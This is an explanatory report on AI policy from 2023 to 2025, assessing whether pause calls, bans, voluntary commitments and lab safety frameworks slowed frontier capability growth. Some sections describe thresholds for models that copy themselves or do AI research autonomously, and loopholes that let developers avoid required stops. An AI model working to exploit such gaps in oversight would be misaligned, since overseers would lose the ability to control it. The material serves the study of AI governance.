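# Policy changes by AI labs and governments from 2023 to 2025, and whether they slowed frontier capability development

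## What it means to slow frontier AI development

Between 2023 and 2025, AI companies and governments adopted many measures aimed at the most capable AI models. Companies signed pledges and published safety frameworks, which are policies that require safeguards when a model has dangerous abilities. Governments ordered developers to report large training runs, arranged to test models before release, restricted the sale of advanced chips to China and passed laws on the largest models. Most of these measures had a purpose other than slowing development, such as security or public knowledge, so a measure may have succeeded even if it slowed nothing. Supporters and critics have nonetheless treated several of them as ways to slow development, and whether they had that effect is a factual question.

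A measure slowed frontier AI development only if it existed, changed what someone did, and through that change slowed the growth of what frontier models can do. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability reached at its date. Dates and documents can show that a measure existed. Its effect on growth is much harder to establish, partly because outsiders mostly see release and disclosure rather than growth itself. Release is when a company makes a model available to people outside it, and disclosure is when a company tells outsiders about a model's abilities, risks or training. Capability development is the work behind both, which consists of research, training, and the use of models inside the company to do more research. A measure can change release dates and add many test results to the public record without changing development.

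### The GPT-4 gap

According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document released with the model, GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. That month, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts, eventually more than 50, to attack the model and look for dangerous abilities. OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public on 14 March 2023, about seven months after training ended, and spent six of those months on safety research, risk assessment and revision.

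OpenAI's staff had access to GPT-4's abilities before the model's public release in March 2023. OpenAI reported on the release page that they had been using it for programming, customer support, sales and content moderation. A company that holds back a finished model can also keep its chips and researchers working on the next one.

OpenAI kept adjusting the model with human feedback, however, in the months after it "finished training" in August. OpenAI believed that the model's capabilities came mainly from the earlier, larger stage of training and that the feedback stage did not improve its exam scores, which supports the August date. But OpenAI also noted that the final version had a longer context (the amount of text a model can take in at once) and was better at problem-solving than the versions it had given the Alignment Research Center, an outside group, to test. Some development therefore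 continued alongside the safety work during those months.

A late release could also slow development through its effect on rivals, since a launch shows competitors what is possible and creates customers for imitations. OpenAI recruited forecasters to estimate how different launch plans would affect the pace of the field. They predicted that holding GPT-4 back for a further six months would reduce acceleration, as would a quieter launch. Nobody has measured the actual effect. A late release is not itself a slowdown in development, so anyone who claims that it caused one has to show that rivals slowed down as a result.

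### From chips to release

Development starts long before the main training run. OpenAI spent two years rebuilding its software and designing a supercomputer with Microsoft's cloud business, Azure. It trained GPT-3.5 to test the system, and used models trained with a ten-thousandth of the computing power to predict how well GPT-4 would learn. A policy can target this stage by limiting the supply of chips, electricity or skilled staff. These limits affect every later stage, but slowly, because chips already in a data centre keep working.

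The next stage is training, which Meta described in unusual detail in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Meta's engineers filtered and de-duplicated web text, then trained small models to choose the data mixture, which was about half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in various languages. In pre-training, the large model learned to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. In post-training, Meta tuned it on examples of good answers and on human preferences between answers, and added tool use, stronger coding and safety measures. A government can require a report when a training run passes a certain size, and a company can promise to stop training if tests along the way reveal a dangerous ability. A rule that covers only pre-training misses the capability gains from post-training.

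Once a model is trained, the company can use it internally before releasing it. Rules that apply only at release do not cover this internal use, which matters more as models get better at research, because a developer can speed up its own work with a model it has not released. Release is the last stage, when outside testing, approval procedures and conditions on sale apply. A long enough delay at this stage might also slow development, because sales help pay for the next round of chips. Disclosure requirements can apply at any stage, but they slow development only if someone acts on the information disclosed or if the paperwork takes staff and time from research.

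### Slower, later, or overtaken

Suppose frontier capability rises by 10 points a year on some index. A policy that cuts the rate to 7 points leaves the frontier 3 points lower than it would have been after one year and 6 points lower after two, and the gap keeps growing. A policy that stops all frontier work for three months and then lets it resume at the old speed leaves a constant gap of 2.5 points. People call both policies "slowing AI", but the second only delays progress by three months and doesn't change its rate afterward.

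If the three-month stop affects only one company, it may not delay the frontier at all, because a rival may reach the same level in the meantime. This is more likely when competitors are close. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) found the ten best models of late 2025 so close together that they judged the leading companies to be probably a few months apart. Similarly, a policy may be meant only to hold one country back, and it can succeed without slowing the development of the world's best models at all.

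### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that go into training a model. It is the one input to development that outsiders can estimate with a line of arithmetic:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition as the model makes its prediction, and in about four more operations as the training procedure works out how to correct it. That makes six. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

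6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This matches the figure that Meta published, and it is almost 50 times the compute of the largest Llama 2 model.

Some models, called mixtures of experts, use only a fraction of their parameters on each token. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, explains that the formula counts only the active parameters for these models. A model with 400 billion parameters that uses 40 billion per token would need a tenth of the compute that an ordinary model of the same size needs for the same text.

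Lawmakers like compute because a developer can calculate it before training begins, and several laws and orders of the period based developers' duties on it. But it is only a rough proxy for capability. The formula applied to pre-training tokens leaves out failed runs, small experiments and most of the work after pre-training. Better methods also let developers get more capability from the same number of operations, so a limit on compute restricts only one input to capability.

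### How to read the two capability measures

Capability itself has no natural unit. Researchers usually test models on benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with known answers, but a benchmark stops being informative once the best models get nearly everything right, and two models often have no benchmark in common. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, is an attempt to get round this by stitching many benchmarks together. The method comes from Ho and colleagues, whose study Google DeepMind funded. They gave every model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assumed that

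score = σ(α × (C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope fixes how quickly scores rise as models improve. Starting from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, they had a computer search for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced all the scores together. A weak model and a strong one can then sit on the same scale without ever having taken the same test, provided that other models link them.

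The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, as with degrees Celsius. On the public index, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the distance between them. Because the zero point is arbitrary, a model at 150 is not 15% more capable than one at 130. Whether one point equals another also depends on the assumed curve. With a slope of 1, a rise from 50% to 73% on a benchmark counts as much as a rise from 88% to 95%.

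A single score also doesn't show which tasks a model is relatively good or bad at. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models tended to score higher than predicted on a coding benchmark and lower than predicted on an image-based one. The estimates are also imprecise. In Epoch AI's table, the original GPT-4 scores 126.2, with a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1.

The time horizon, from the non-profit METR, comes in units that people recognise. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, from picking out a script by its file name (3 seconds) to speeding up a program for testing trading strategies (8 hours). They paid skilled professionals to attempt most of them, recorded how long the successful attempts took, and estimated the times for 21 tasks themselves. AI models then tried each task about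 eight times. For each model the researchers fitted a curve of the same S-shape:

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and β is how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the model's time horizon. A horizon of two hours means that the model succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. It does not mean that the model can work unattended for two hours or that it is reliable at such tasks. Horizons for 80% success are four to six times shorter.

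One doubling means that the tasks a model completes half the time now take a person twice as long. The doublings are probably not equal steps for the model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that difficulty barely changes between tasks of about 2 minutes and tasks of about 30. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Human time also depends on who does the task. On a small set of METR's own programming tasks, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code.

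One measure can be roughly converted to the other. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale predicted the logarithm of the time horizon fairly well, and by their formula one doubling of the time horizon is between four and five ECI points. This is a rule of thumb based on 2025 data.

The standard charts of both measures date each model by its release or announcement. GPT-4 appears in March 2023, seven months after it finished training. If every company began holding finished models for an extra three months, the charts would show a dip that looked just like a pause in development, while earlier releases would produce a spurt.

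### Four kinds of evidence

A documented stop in training is the most direct evidence about development, because it shows a developer doing less of it. Its main weakness is that it doesn't show whether the stop slowed overall progress, since staff and chips can move to another project and competitors carry on. Even if the whole field stopped for two weeks, the imaginary 10-point-a-year line above would be only about 0.4 points lower, far too little for anyone to detect in the ECI.

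Researchers can instead look for a break in the trend of capabilities around the time of a policy change. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for such breaks by fitting eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record, checking how well each curve predicted later models, then extending the early part by one observation and repeating the check. However, a break, or the lack of one, does not show whether the policy had an effect, because the path capabilities would have taken without it cannot be observed. For example, reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, arrived in September 2024, and gains from them could hide a slowdown caused by policy. The data are also sparse. In Epoch AI's figures, no model surpassed GPT-4 until Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, so the frontier for the whole of 2023 consists of one model. Epoch AI also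 cautions that the capability measures in which it found a change of pace lean towards programming and mathematics, so they may not reflect other abilities.

Comparing places or companies under different rules can help estimate what would have happened without a policy. If chip limits hold back one country's developers, for example, they should fall behind developers elsewhere. But the groups differ from the start and influence each other afterwards. A company may have chosen strict rules because it was already more cautious than others. Developers also learn from each other's papers, build on openly published models such as Meta's Llama 3.1, and train models on the outputs of other models (distillation). All three narrow the gap that the comparison is meant to measure.

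The remaining evidence is the testimony of insiders, who alone know what a company planned and why it changed its plans, but who also have reputations and products to protect. For example, in the GPT-4 System Card, OpenAI gave concern about a race between developers as one reason for spending six months on safety before launch. On the release page, OpenAI said the same six months of work had also made GPT-4 more factual and easier to steer, which any company would want from a product it was about to sell. Both accounts can be true, but neither says when OpenAI would have launched without safety concerns, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the seven months before launch was delay.

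## The pause letter, early restrictions and first pledges, March to September 2023

The Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns for AI regulation, and its founders include the physicist Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype. The letter concerned the training of AI systems, while most of the measures that followed over the next six months concerned finished products or promises about testing.

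### The request for a six-month pause

The Future of Life Institute asked all AI labs to immediately pause training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key developers. If labs could not arrange this quickly, it said, governments should impose a moratorium. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, and independent experts would check that developers followed them. The institute said it was not asking for a pause in AI development in general. Nine days later, in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), it repeated that other research could continue and that existing products could stay on the market.

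The institute's FAQs, however, described the limit as models "larger than GPT-4", which is a different test because a smaller model can be more powerful than a larger one. The letter also set no compute threshold. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size or training compute, so a rival that wanted to comply would have had to guess the limit.

Even full compliance with the pause letter would probably have delayed the field's progress by less than six months. Labs could have kept running small experiments, collecting data and installing chips during the pause, which would have left them better prepared for large training runs afterwards. Developers still working towards GPT-4's level would not have had to pause at all.

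More than 1,100 people, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, had signed the letter by 29 March, when Fortune (2023) reported on it. The count on the letter's page has since reached 31,810. The Future of Life Institute also advertised the support of Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. None of these four ran a leading AI developer at the time, but in 2026 executives and employees of the leading developers were among those calling for a slower pace.

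OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented when Fortune published its report, and none of them later announced a pause. The Decoder (2023) reported in an 8 June update that the new Google DeepMind team was developing Gemini, a successor to Google's existing models. Google released Gemini in December and said it outperformed GPT-4 on most benchmarks. Musk started a competitor, xAI, less than four months after signing the letter, and the Center for AI Safety covered the launch in its newsletter that July.

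Other developers also released new models in those months, including Anthropic's Claude 2 and Meta's Llama 2. These were weaker than GPT-4, so training them was compatible with the letter. Epoch AI's chart shows a flat frontier after GPT-4. A simpler explanation than a pause is that the other developers, who kept training throughout, had not yet caught up.

### Why OpenAI was not training GPT-5

OpenAI was the developer best placed to train a model more powerful than GPT-4, but for a while it apparently wasn't doing so. At a Massachusetts Institute of Technology event on 13 April 2023, the researcher Lex Fridman asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the letter. According to Gizmodo, Altman replied that an earlier version had claimed OpenAI was training GPT-5. "We are not, and won't for some time," he said, calling the letter "sort of silly" in that respect.

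Altman was correcting a claim that the drafters had made before the letter was published. If he was right, OpenAI had not begun training GPT-5 when they wrote it, so the letter cannot have been the reason training had not started. At most, the letter could have lengthened the wait, and Altman gave no sign that it had. He also criticised the letter, which he would have had little reason to do if OpenAI had changed its plans in response.

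OpenAI had other reasons to wait. It had released GPT-4 only a month earlier. Meyer (2023) reported on 18 April, in *OpenAI's Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over*, that Altman was also expressing doubts that making models larger was the way to improve them. Altman had an interest in saying this while facing calls for a moratorium, so the remark is weak evidence of OpenAI's plans. It still offers a reason for delaying a larger run that is unrelated to the letter.

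An internal schedule could show whether OpenAI had planned a GPT-5 run for the spring or summer of 2023 and postponed it after 22 March, but the company has not published one. The available evidence shows that the letter and the gap in training coincided, but not that the letter caused the gap.

"GPT-5" is also only a name for one future model, and OpenAI could do a lot of other work without training it. At the same event, Altman said the company was "doing other things on top of GPT-4" with safety issues the letter had left out, as quoted in The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman*. He did not say what these things were. They could have included further post-training, so his statement does not establish that OpenAI had paused capability development. Holding off on GPT-5 was also not the pause the institute had requested, because nobody outside the company could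 verify it and Google was not taking part.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

Italy restricted a finished product, ChatGPT, while the letter's signatories were asking for a halt to training. At the end of March 2023, its data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and by 1 April people in Italy could no longer use ChatGPT. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) reports that the Garante saw no legal basis for collecting and storing personal data on a mass scale to train the system.

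That objection did concern training. If the authority had fully enforced it, OpenAI might have had to remove data and retrain. Instead, the authority let the service return on 28 April after OpenAI made much smaller changes. OpenAI published an explanation of the personal data it used for training, gave people in Europe a form for objecting to that use, and asked Italian users to confirm their age. These changes did not require OpenAI to retrain GPT-4 or postpone a new model.

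The order did create a natural experiment on the people who lost access. Kreitmeir and Raschky collected the public activity of more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared users in Italy with users in Austria, France and Spain on four working days before the ban (27 to 30 March) and four after it (3 to 6 April), stopping before the Easter holiday. Their method, called difference-in-differences, comes down to a subtraction:

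effect = (Italy after − Italy before) − (other countries after − other countries before)

The second bracket represents what would have happened in Italy without the ban. This works only if programmers in all four countries would otherwise have followed similar trends, so the researchers also adjusted for differing trends. As a check, they repeated the analysis for two periods without a ban, an earlier week and the week before Easter in 2022, and found mostly small and insignificant effects.

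On an average day about 23% of users did some productive work on GitHub. The ban raised that figure by an estimated 0.6 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The published standard error implies a 95% range from a fall of about 4% to a rise of about 9% in the chance of working on a given day. Users with newer accounts became roughly 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days of the ban, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Users as a whole became less likely to close an "issue", GitHub's term for a reported bug or task. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's faulty code may have been slowing beginners down, though they allow that the tool may simply have distracted them.

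The first version of the study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), was written while the ban was still in force. It used hourly data on about 8,000 professional users and found that Italian output fell by around half for two working days before recovering. The two versions use different samples and measures of output, but the larger study supersedes the first, and its overall result is hard to reconcile with a halving.

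Even if the halving had been real, it would have shown only that programmers in Italy depended on ChatGPT, not how fast OpenAI was building its next model. The order cut off customers in one country from a finished model, but OpenAI's researchers kept their chips, their data and their own access to GPT-4. Customers in Italy could also still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that ran on OpenAI's technology, and Google searches for services that disguise a user's location jumped after the ban. A restriction of this kind would affect frontier training only if a developer lost enough revenue or user data to change its plans, and four weeks without one country could hardly have done that.

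### China's rules for services offered to the public

China adopted a lasting version of the same approach, controlling public access but leaving companies considerable freedom before release. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services came into force on 15 August 2023 and apply to companies that offer generated text, images or other content to the public in mainland China. Under Article 17, a company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the authorities. This category is broad enough to include a public general-purpose chatbot.

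Article 2 of the Measures exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A Chinese developer could therefore train a model of any size and use it for its own research without first passing the assessment. Providers that offered AI to the public did have some training duties, such as using data from lawful sources. These duties may have taken staff time and reduced the text they could use, but the Measures set no limit on compute or capability.

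There is some evidence that the approval process delayed launches. Baidu, the Chinese search company, presented its chatbot Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023 but at first opened it only to invited users. It opened the service to the general public on 31 August, just over two weeks after the Measures took effect, and several other Chinese developers opened theirs at about the same time. The companies would be unlikely to launch together if each were only waiting for its own product to be ready, so permission from the authorities probably determined the date. The process delayed Ernie Bot's public opening by at most five and a half months, and perhaps by less, because Baidu may also have restricted access while it fixed errors or added servers. Baidu kept improving the underlying model while the public waited, and in June it announced a new version, Ernie 3.5.

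### The White House commitments

The United States relied on promises. On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined in September, including Nvidia and IBM, and Apple signed in July 2024. The fullest account of what they then did comes from Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

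The companies made eight commitments. They promised to have staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and reward outsiders for reporting flaws. They also promised to mark AI-generated sound and images, publish their models' abilities and limits, and study risks to society. The last commitment, to help apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change, included support for research and development of frontier systems. None of the eight limited the size of the models a company could train or set a point at which it had to stop.

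The scope was also narrow. The July text covered only models more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, so the commitments did not apply to a new model slightly weaker than GPT-4. In September the White House widened the definition for the new signatories to cover any model more powerful than the company's own best.

Wang and colleagues turned the text into 30 yes-or-no questions. They split the promise to study risks to society, for example, into four questions: whether the company empowers its trust and safety team, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. They looked for evidence in what each of the 16 companies had itself published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

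The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%), ahead of Anthropic at 80% and Google at 76.7%. Apple scored lowest, at 13.3%. Of the commitments, marking AI-generated content scored highest, at 92.2%, but half the companies had nothing to mark because they made no audio or image models. The eight that made such models averaged 83.9%.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average score for this commitment as 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results. The lower figure fits the scores they describe. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero, three met two of the three requirements, and the other two met at most one each, which adds up to no more than 8 of 48 possible points, or 17%. On individual questions, all 16 companies earned the point for reporting their models' capabilities, which a company has commercial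 reasons to do anyway. None earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

The 53% average is an unreliable measure of how many promises the companies kept. Scores depended on public disclosure, but only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, so a company that guarded its weights carefully without saying so could score zero on security. The researchers were also lenient in places. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because of its work with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

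The scores are even weaker evidence of whether the commitments changed companies' conduct. Wang and colleagues scored each company only once and did not score companies that never signed, so there is no earlier score or control group to compare with. The first seven signatories averaged 69.0% and the September group 44.6%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the scoring, and the researchers guess that the first group scored higher because its business practices already suited the commitments better. OpenAI, for example, began outside testing of GPT-4 almost a year before it promised the White House that it would do such testing.

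Red-teaming is the commitment most likely to have delayed anything, because a company that has to test a model before release may release it later. Showing such a delay would require finding a company that tested for longer than it had planned because of the promise, and the study contains no such case. Its evidence is about disclosure, which the commitments may well have improved, and it found no sign of slower training.

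### OpenAI's promise of computing power

On 5 July, two weeks before the White House announcement, OpenAI announced a new team in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Two of its best-known researchers, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, would lead the team. Computing power is the main physical input to AI development, and OpenAI promised to devote 20% of what it had "secured to date" to the problem over four years.

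OpenAI's promise could have slowed capability development by taking chips away from it, but the wording limited how much. The promise covered a fixed amount, a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the company was buying more. If its computing power doubled every year, that amount would fall from 20% of the total at the start to 10% after one year and 2.5% after three. OpenAI also didn't say how it would spread the amount over the four years. If it meant 5% of the 2023 level each year, the share after three years would be about 0.6%.

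One source in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) said that even the team did not know which reading was right. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20%. It got a much smaller amount through OpenAI's ordinary quarterly budget, and managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips between budgets. OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024, less than a year into its planned four, after Sutskever and Leike had both resigned.

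Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared for their jobs or their shares in the company, and OpenAI did not respond to his request for comment. Leike publicly supported part of their account after resigning, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that its research was becoming harder. He did not give a percentage, so the claim that the team came nowhere near 20% comes only from the anonymous sources. Those sources also disagreed about the cause. Five said that the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman, who soon returned, while another said that it had existed from the beginning.

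If these accounts are right, OpenAI did not move much computing power from capability work to the new team. It is also doubtful that keeping the promise would have slowed the company down. The team's central goal was to build an AI system that could do alignment research (work on making AI systems act as people intend) at roughly human level, and then run it on vast amounts of computing power. Such a system could probably have helped with other AI research too.

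## Company pledges to stop at danger thresholds, September 2023 to February 2025

On 19 September 2023, two months after signing the White House commitments, Anthropic published a policy that set a point at which it had to stop development, which the commitments did not do. OpenAI published its own safety framework in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. On paper, the companies had accepted that they might have to interrupt capability development.

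The design came largely from ARC Evals, the team at the Alignment Research Center that had tested GPT-4 for OpenAI and later became METR. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*, the team helped Anthropic write its policy. A week after Anthropic published the policy, the team explained the general idea for other developers in a post, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023).

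A developer that follows the method first names a dangerous ability, such as helping someone with little training to make a biological weapon, and decides what level of it would be too much, called the capability threshold. The developer then tests its models against the threshold at set intervals, including during training. Training continues unless a model reaches the threshold, at which point the developer needs stronger safeguards, mainly security against theft of the model and barriers against misuse. If these are not in place, it stops training until they are. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) describes the core idea as "evaluation-gated scaling", where scaling means making models more capable, whether through more compute or better methods.

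Such a policy does not slow a developer that prepares in time. In the simplest case:

length of stop = date the safeguards are ready − date the model reaches the threshold

A company can avoid having to stop by getting its safeguards ready before a model reaches the danger threshold, but also by setting the threshold high or using tests that miss the dangerous ability.

### One model under Anthropic's policy

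Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. It put Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2, meaning that the model showed early signs of dangerous abilities but did not yet seem to pose a significant risk of catastrophe. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks that tested for early signs of an ability to copy itself and keep running without human help.

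Anthropic's policy required it to test a model in training for ASL-3 abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements made after pre-training. Effective compute accounts for better methods as well as raw operations, so a technique that halves the compute needed for a given result doubles the effective compute of a training run. Anthropic aimed to make the tests trigger when a model would still need six times as much effective compute to reach ASL-3.

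If this model would reach ASL-3 at 60 units of effective compute, the tests should trigger from 10 units upwards. In the worst case, Anthropic tests just before 10 units, finds nothing, and tests again just before 40. The second test triggers while the model is still a third short of ASL-3.

Anthropic can then continue training only if criminals and other non-state attackers are unlikely to be able to steal the model's weights, and a state could steal them only at significant expense. It must also have defined ASL-4 and written tests for it. If these measures are not ready, Anthropic pauses training and checks whether its ASL-3 tests were too sensitive. If they were, it writes better tests, updates the policy and resumes training. If the model is in fact close to ASL-3, training stays paused until the measures are in place. If the model has already passed ASL-3, Anthropic immediately locks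 down the weights, and senior staff, including the chief executive, consider whether to delete them.

Anthropic can release a trained model only if leading experts have attacked it, probably for dozens of hours on each dangerous topic, without getting help that would significantly enable a catastrophe. For internal use, including research, Anthropic has to monitor the model automatically and keep logs for at least 30 days. The monitoring and logging would have added work but would not have kept Anthropic's researchers from using the model to build the next one.

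Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale outstripped its ability to follow its safety procedures. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. A staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, oversaw compliance. Any change to the policy needed approval from Anthropic's board, which had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that could appoint some of the directors.

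### Where OpenAI and Google DeepMind drew the line

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), dated 18 December, covered four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and a model's ability to act on its own. OpenAI would score a model's risk in each category as low, medium, high or critical. For weapons, the score would be medium if the model gave meaningful help to experts who wanted to create a known threat, and high if it gave that help to anyone with basic training in the field or helped an expert develop a new threat. OpenAI planned to repeat its tests whenever effective compute more than doubled, a more frequent schedule than Anthropic's.

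OpenAI would score each model's risk before and after adding safeguards, and apply its limits to the second score. It could release only models rated medium or below, and continue developing only models rated high or below. It defined deployment as releasing a technology "for external impact". OpenAI therefore could not release a model still rated high after safeguards, but its staff could keep using and improving it behind tighter security.

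This gap between the two limits matters most for models that can do AI research. A model that could do open-ended machine-learning tasks on OpenAI's own code would score high for autonomy, and OpenAI expected such a model to speed up AI research immediately. Under the framework, OpenAI could have withheld that model from customers while using it to develop the next one faster. The limit on development would have applied only to a model that could do AI research entirely by itself or that reached the critical level in some other way.

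OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designated, made the decisions. An internal Safety Advisory Group gave recommendations but could not block his decisions, and the board could reverse them. OpenAI described a pause as a last resort that might be necessary. The limit on development did not apply to work that made a model safer. OpenAI's *Paris Summit Update on Voluntary Commitments* (2025) repeats both limits unchanged.

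Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, was looser. It listed seven "critical capability levels" in four areas. One was the ability to roughly triple the pace of algorithmic progress at a leading lab. Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. If a model reached a test threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company would "put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests. It could therefore continue development if those protocols kept the model from reaching a critical level without adequate security.

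Google DeepMind did not name anyone to make that choice. It described several grades of safeguard, the stricter of which included monitoring or restricting internal use, but had not yet decided which grade each dangerous ability required. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) acknowledged that strong safeguards might slow innovation and said the company would weigh the benefits against the risks. It described the risks as "beyond the reach of present-day models". The company aimed to have the framework fully in place by early 2025, and for the rest of 2024 it was largely a plan.

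### The escape clauses

A company that stops alone may let a less careful rival take the lead, so METR suggested an exception in its 2023 proposal. A developer could in some scenarios keep scaling if it believed that its rivals' progress posed unacceptable risks and it had exhausted other ways of preventing those risks, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, its board and governments that it was using the exception and that its own scaling was no longer safe.

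Anthropic's first policy had a narrower exception. The company could envisage loosening its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, if AI could help with the defence. Anthropic would act only in consultation with governments and would make its case publicly as far as possible. Ordinary competition would not justify loosening the restrictions. In a footnote on measuring risk, Anthropic added that catastrophic risk from its own language models would not be acceptable just because other companies' models posed the same risk.

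*Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026) explains that the October 2024 version contained a much wider exception. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. This applied even if the other developer was not a rogue state and catastrophe was not imminent. In return, Anthropic would put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. It reasoned that its own model would add little to a danger that already existed, which is close to the argument it had rejected in the 2023 footnote.

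Even so, the opening of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anyone who read only this summary would have thought the promise was stronger than the full text supported.

A company can also avoid a stop by changing its tests. In an October 2024 review of its policy's first year, Anthropic reported that it had finished its latest tests three days late, and it extended the regular interval between tests from three months to six so that staff would not have to rush them (Anthropic, 2026). It also admitted that its tests in one domain were not explicitly designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and that its techniques could not yet give confident predictions of this kind. This is more serious than a three-day delay because, if the buffer is too small to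 cover the gap between tests, the imaginary model above could pass the ASL-3 threshold before anyone tested it again.

### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to assess the risks of its models, to define thresholds at which the risks would be unacceptable without safeguards, and to explain what it would do if a model reached them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds. The companies had to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Pistillo adds that 17 Chinese developers made a similar set of voluntary commitments in 2024.

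Four more companies joined after Seoul, making 20. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists 12 companies that had published a framework by December 2025. Ten of them had signed in Seoul: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. All ten appear to have published something by the Paris summit, several only days before it. The other six Seoul signatories, IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, were still not on METR's list ten months after the deadline.

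Meta published its framework on 3 February 2025. The framework covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but in it Meta pledged to stop developing any model that reached a critical threshold if the company could not reduce the risk. That threshold was hard to reach, because the model had to "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophes on Meta's list. If a rival's model already made the same attack possible, Meta could argue that its own model did not uniquely enable it, and so keep developing it.

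xAI met the deadline only with a draft, and its finished framework followed in August. Even in the finished version, xAI described its thresholds and procedures as ones that it "may utilize". METR found conditions for halting deployment in xAI's framework but none for halting development. Amazon's framework had the same gap, and across all 12 companies METR found conditions for halting development in eight. A signature in Seoul therefore did not reliably produce a rule that could stop a training run.

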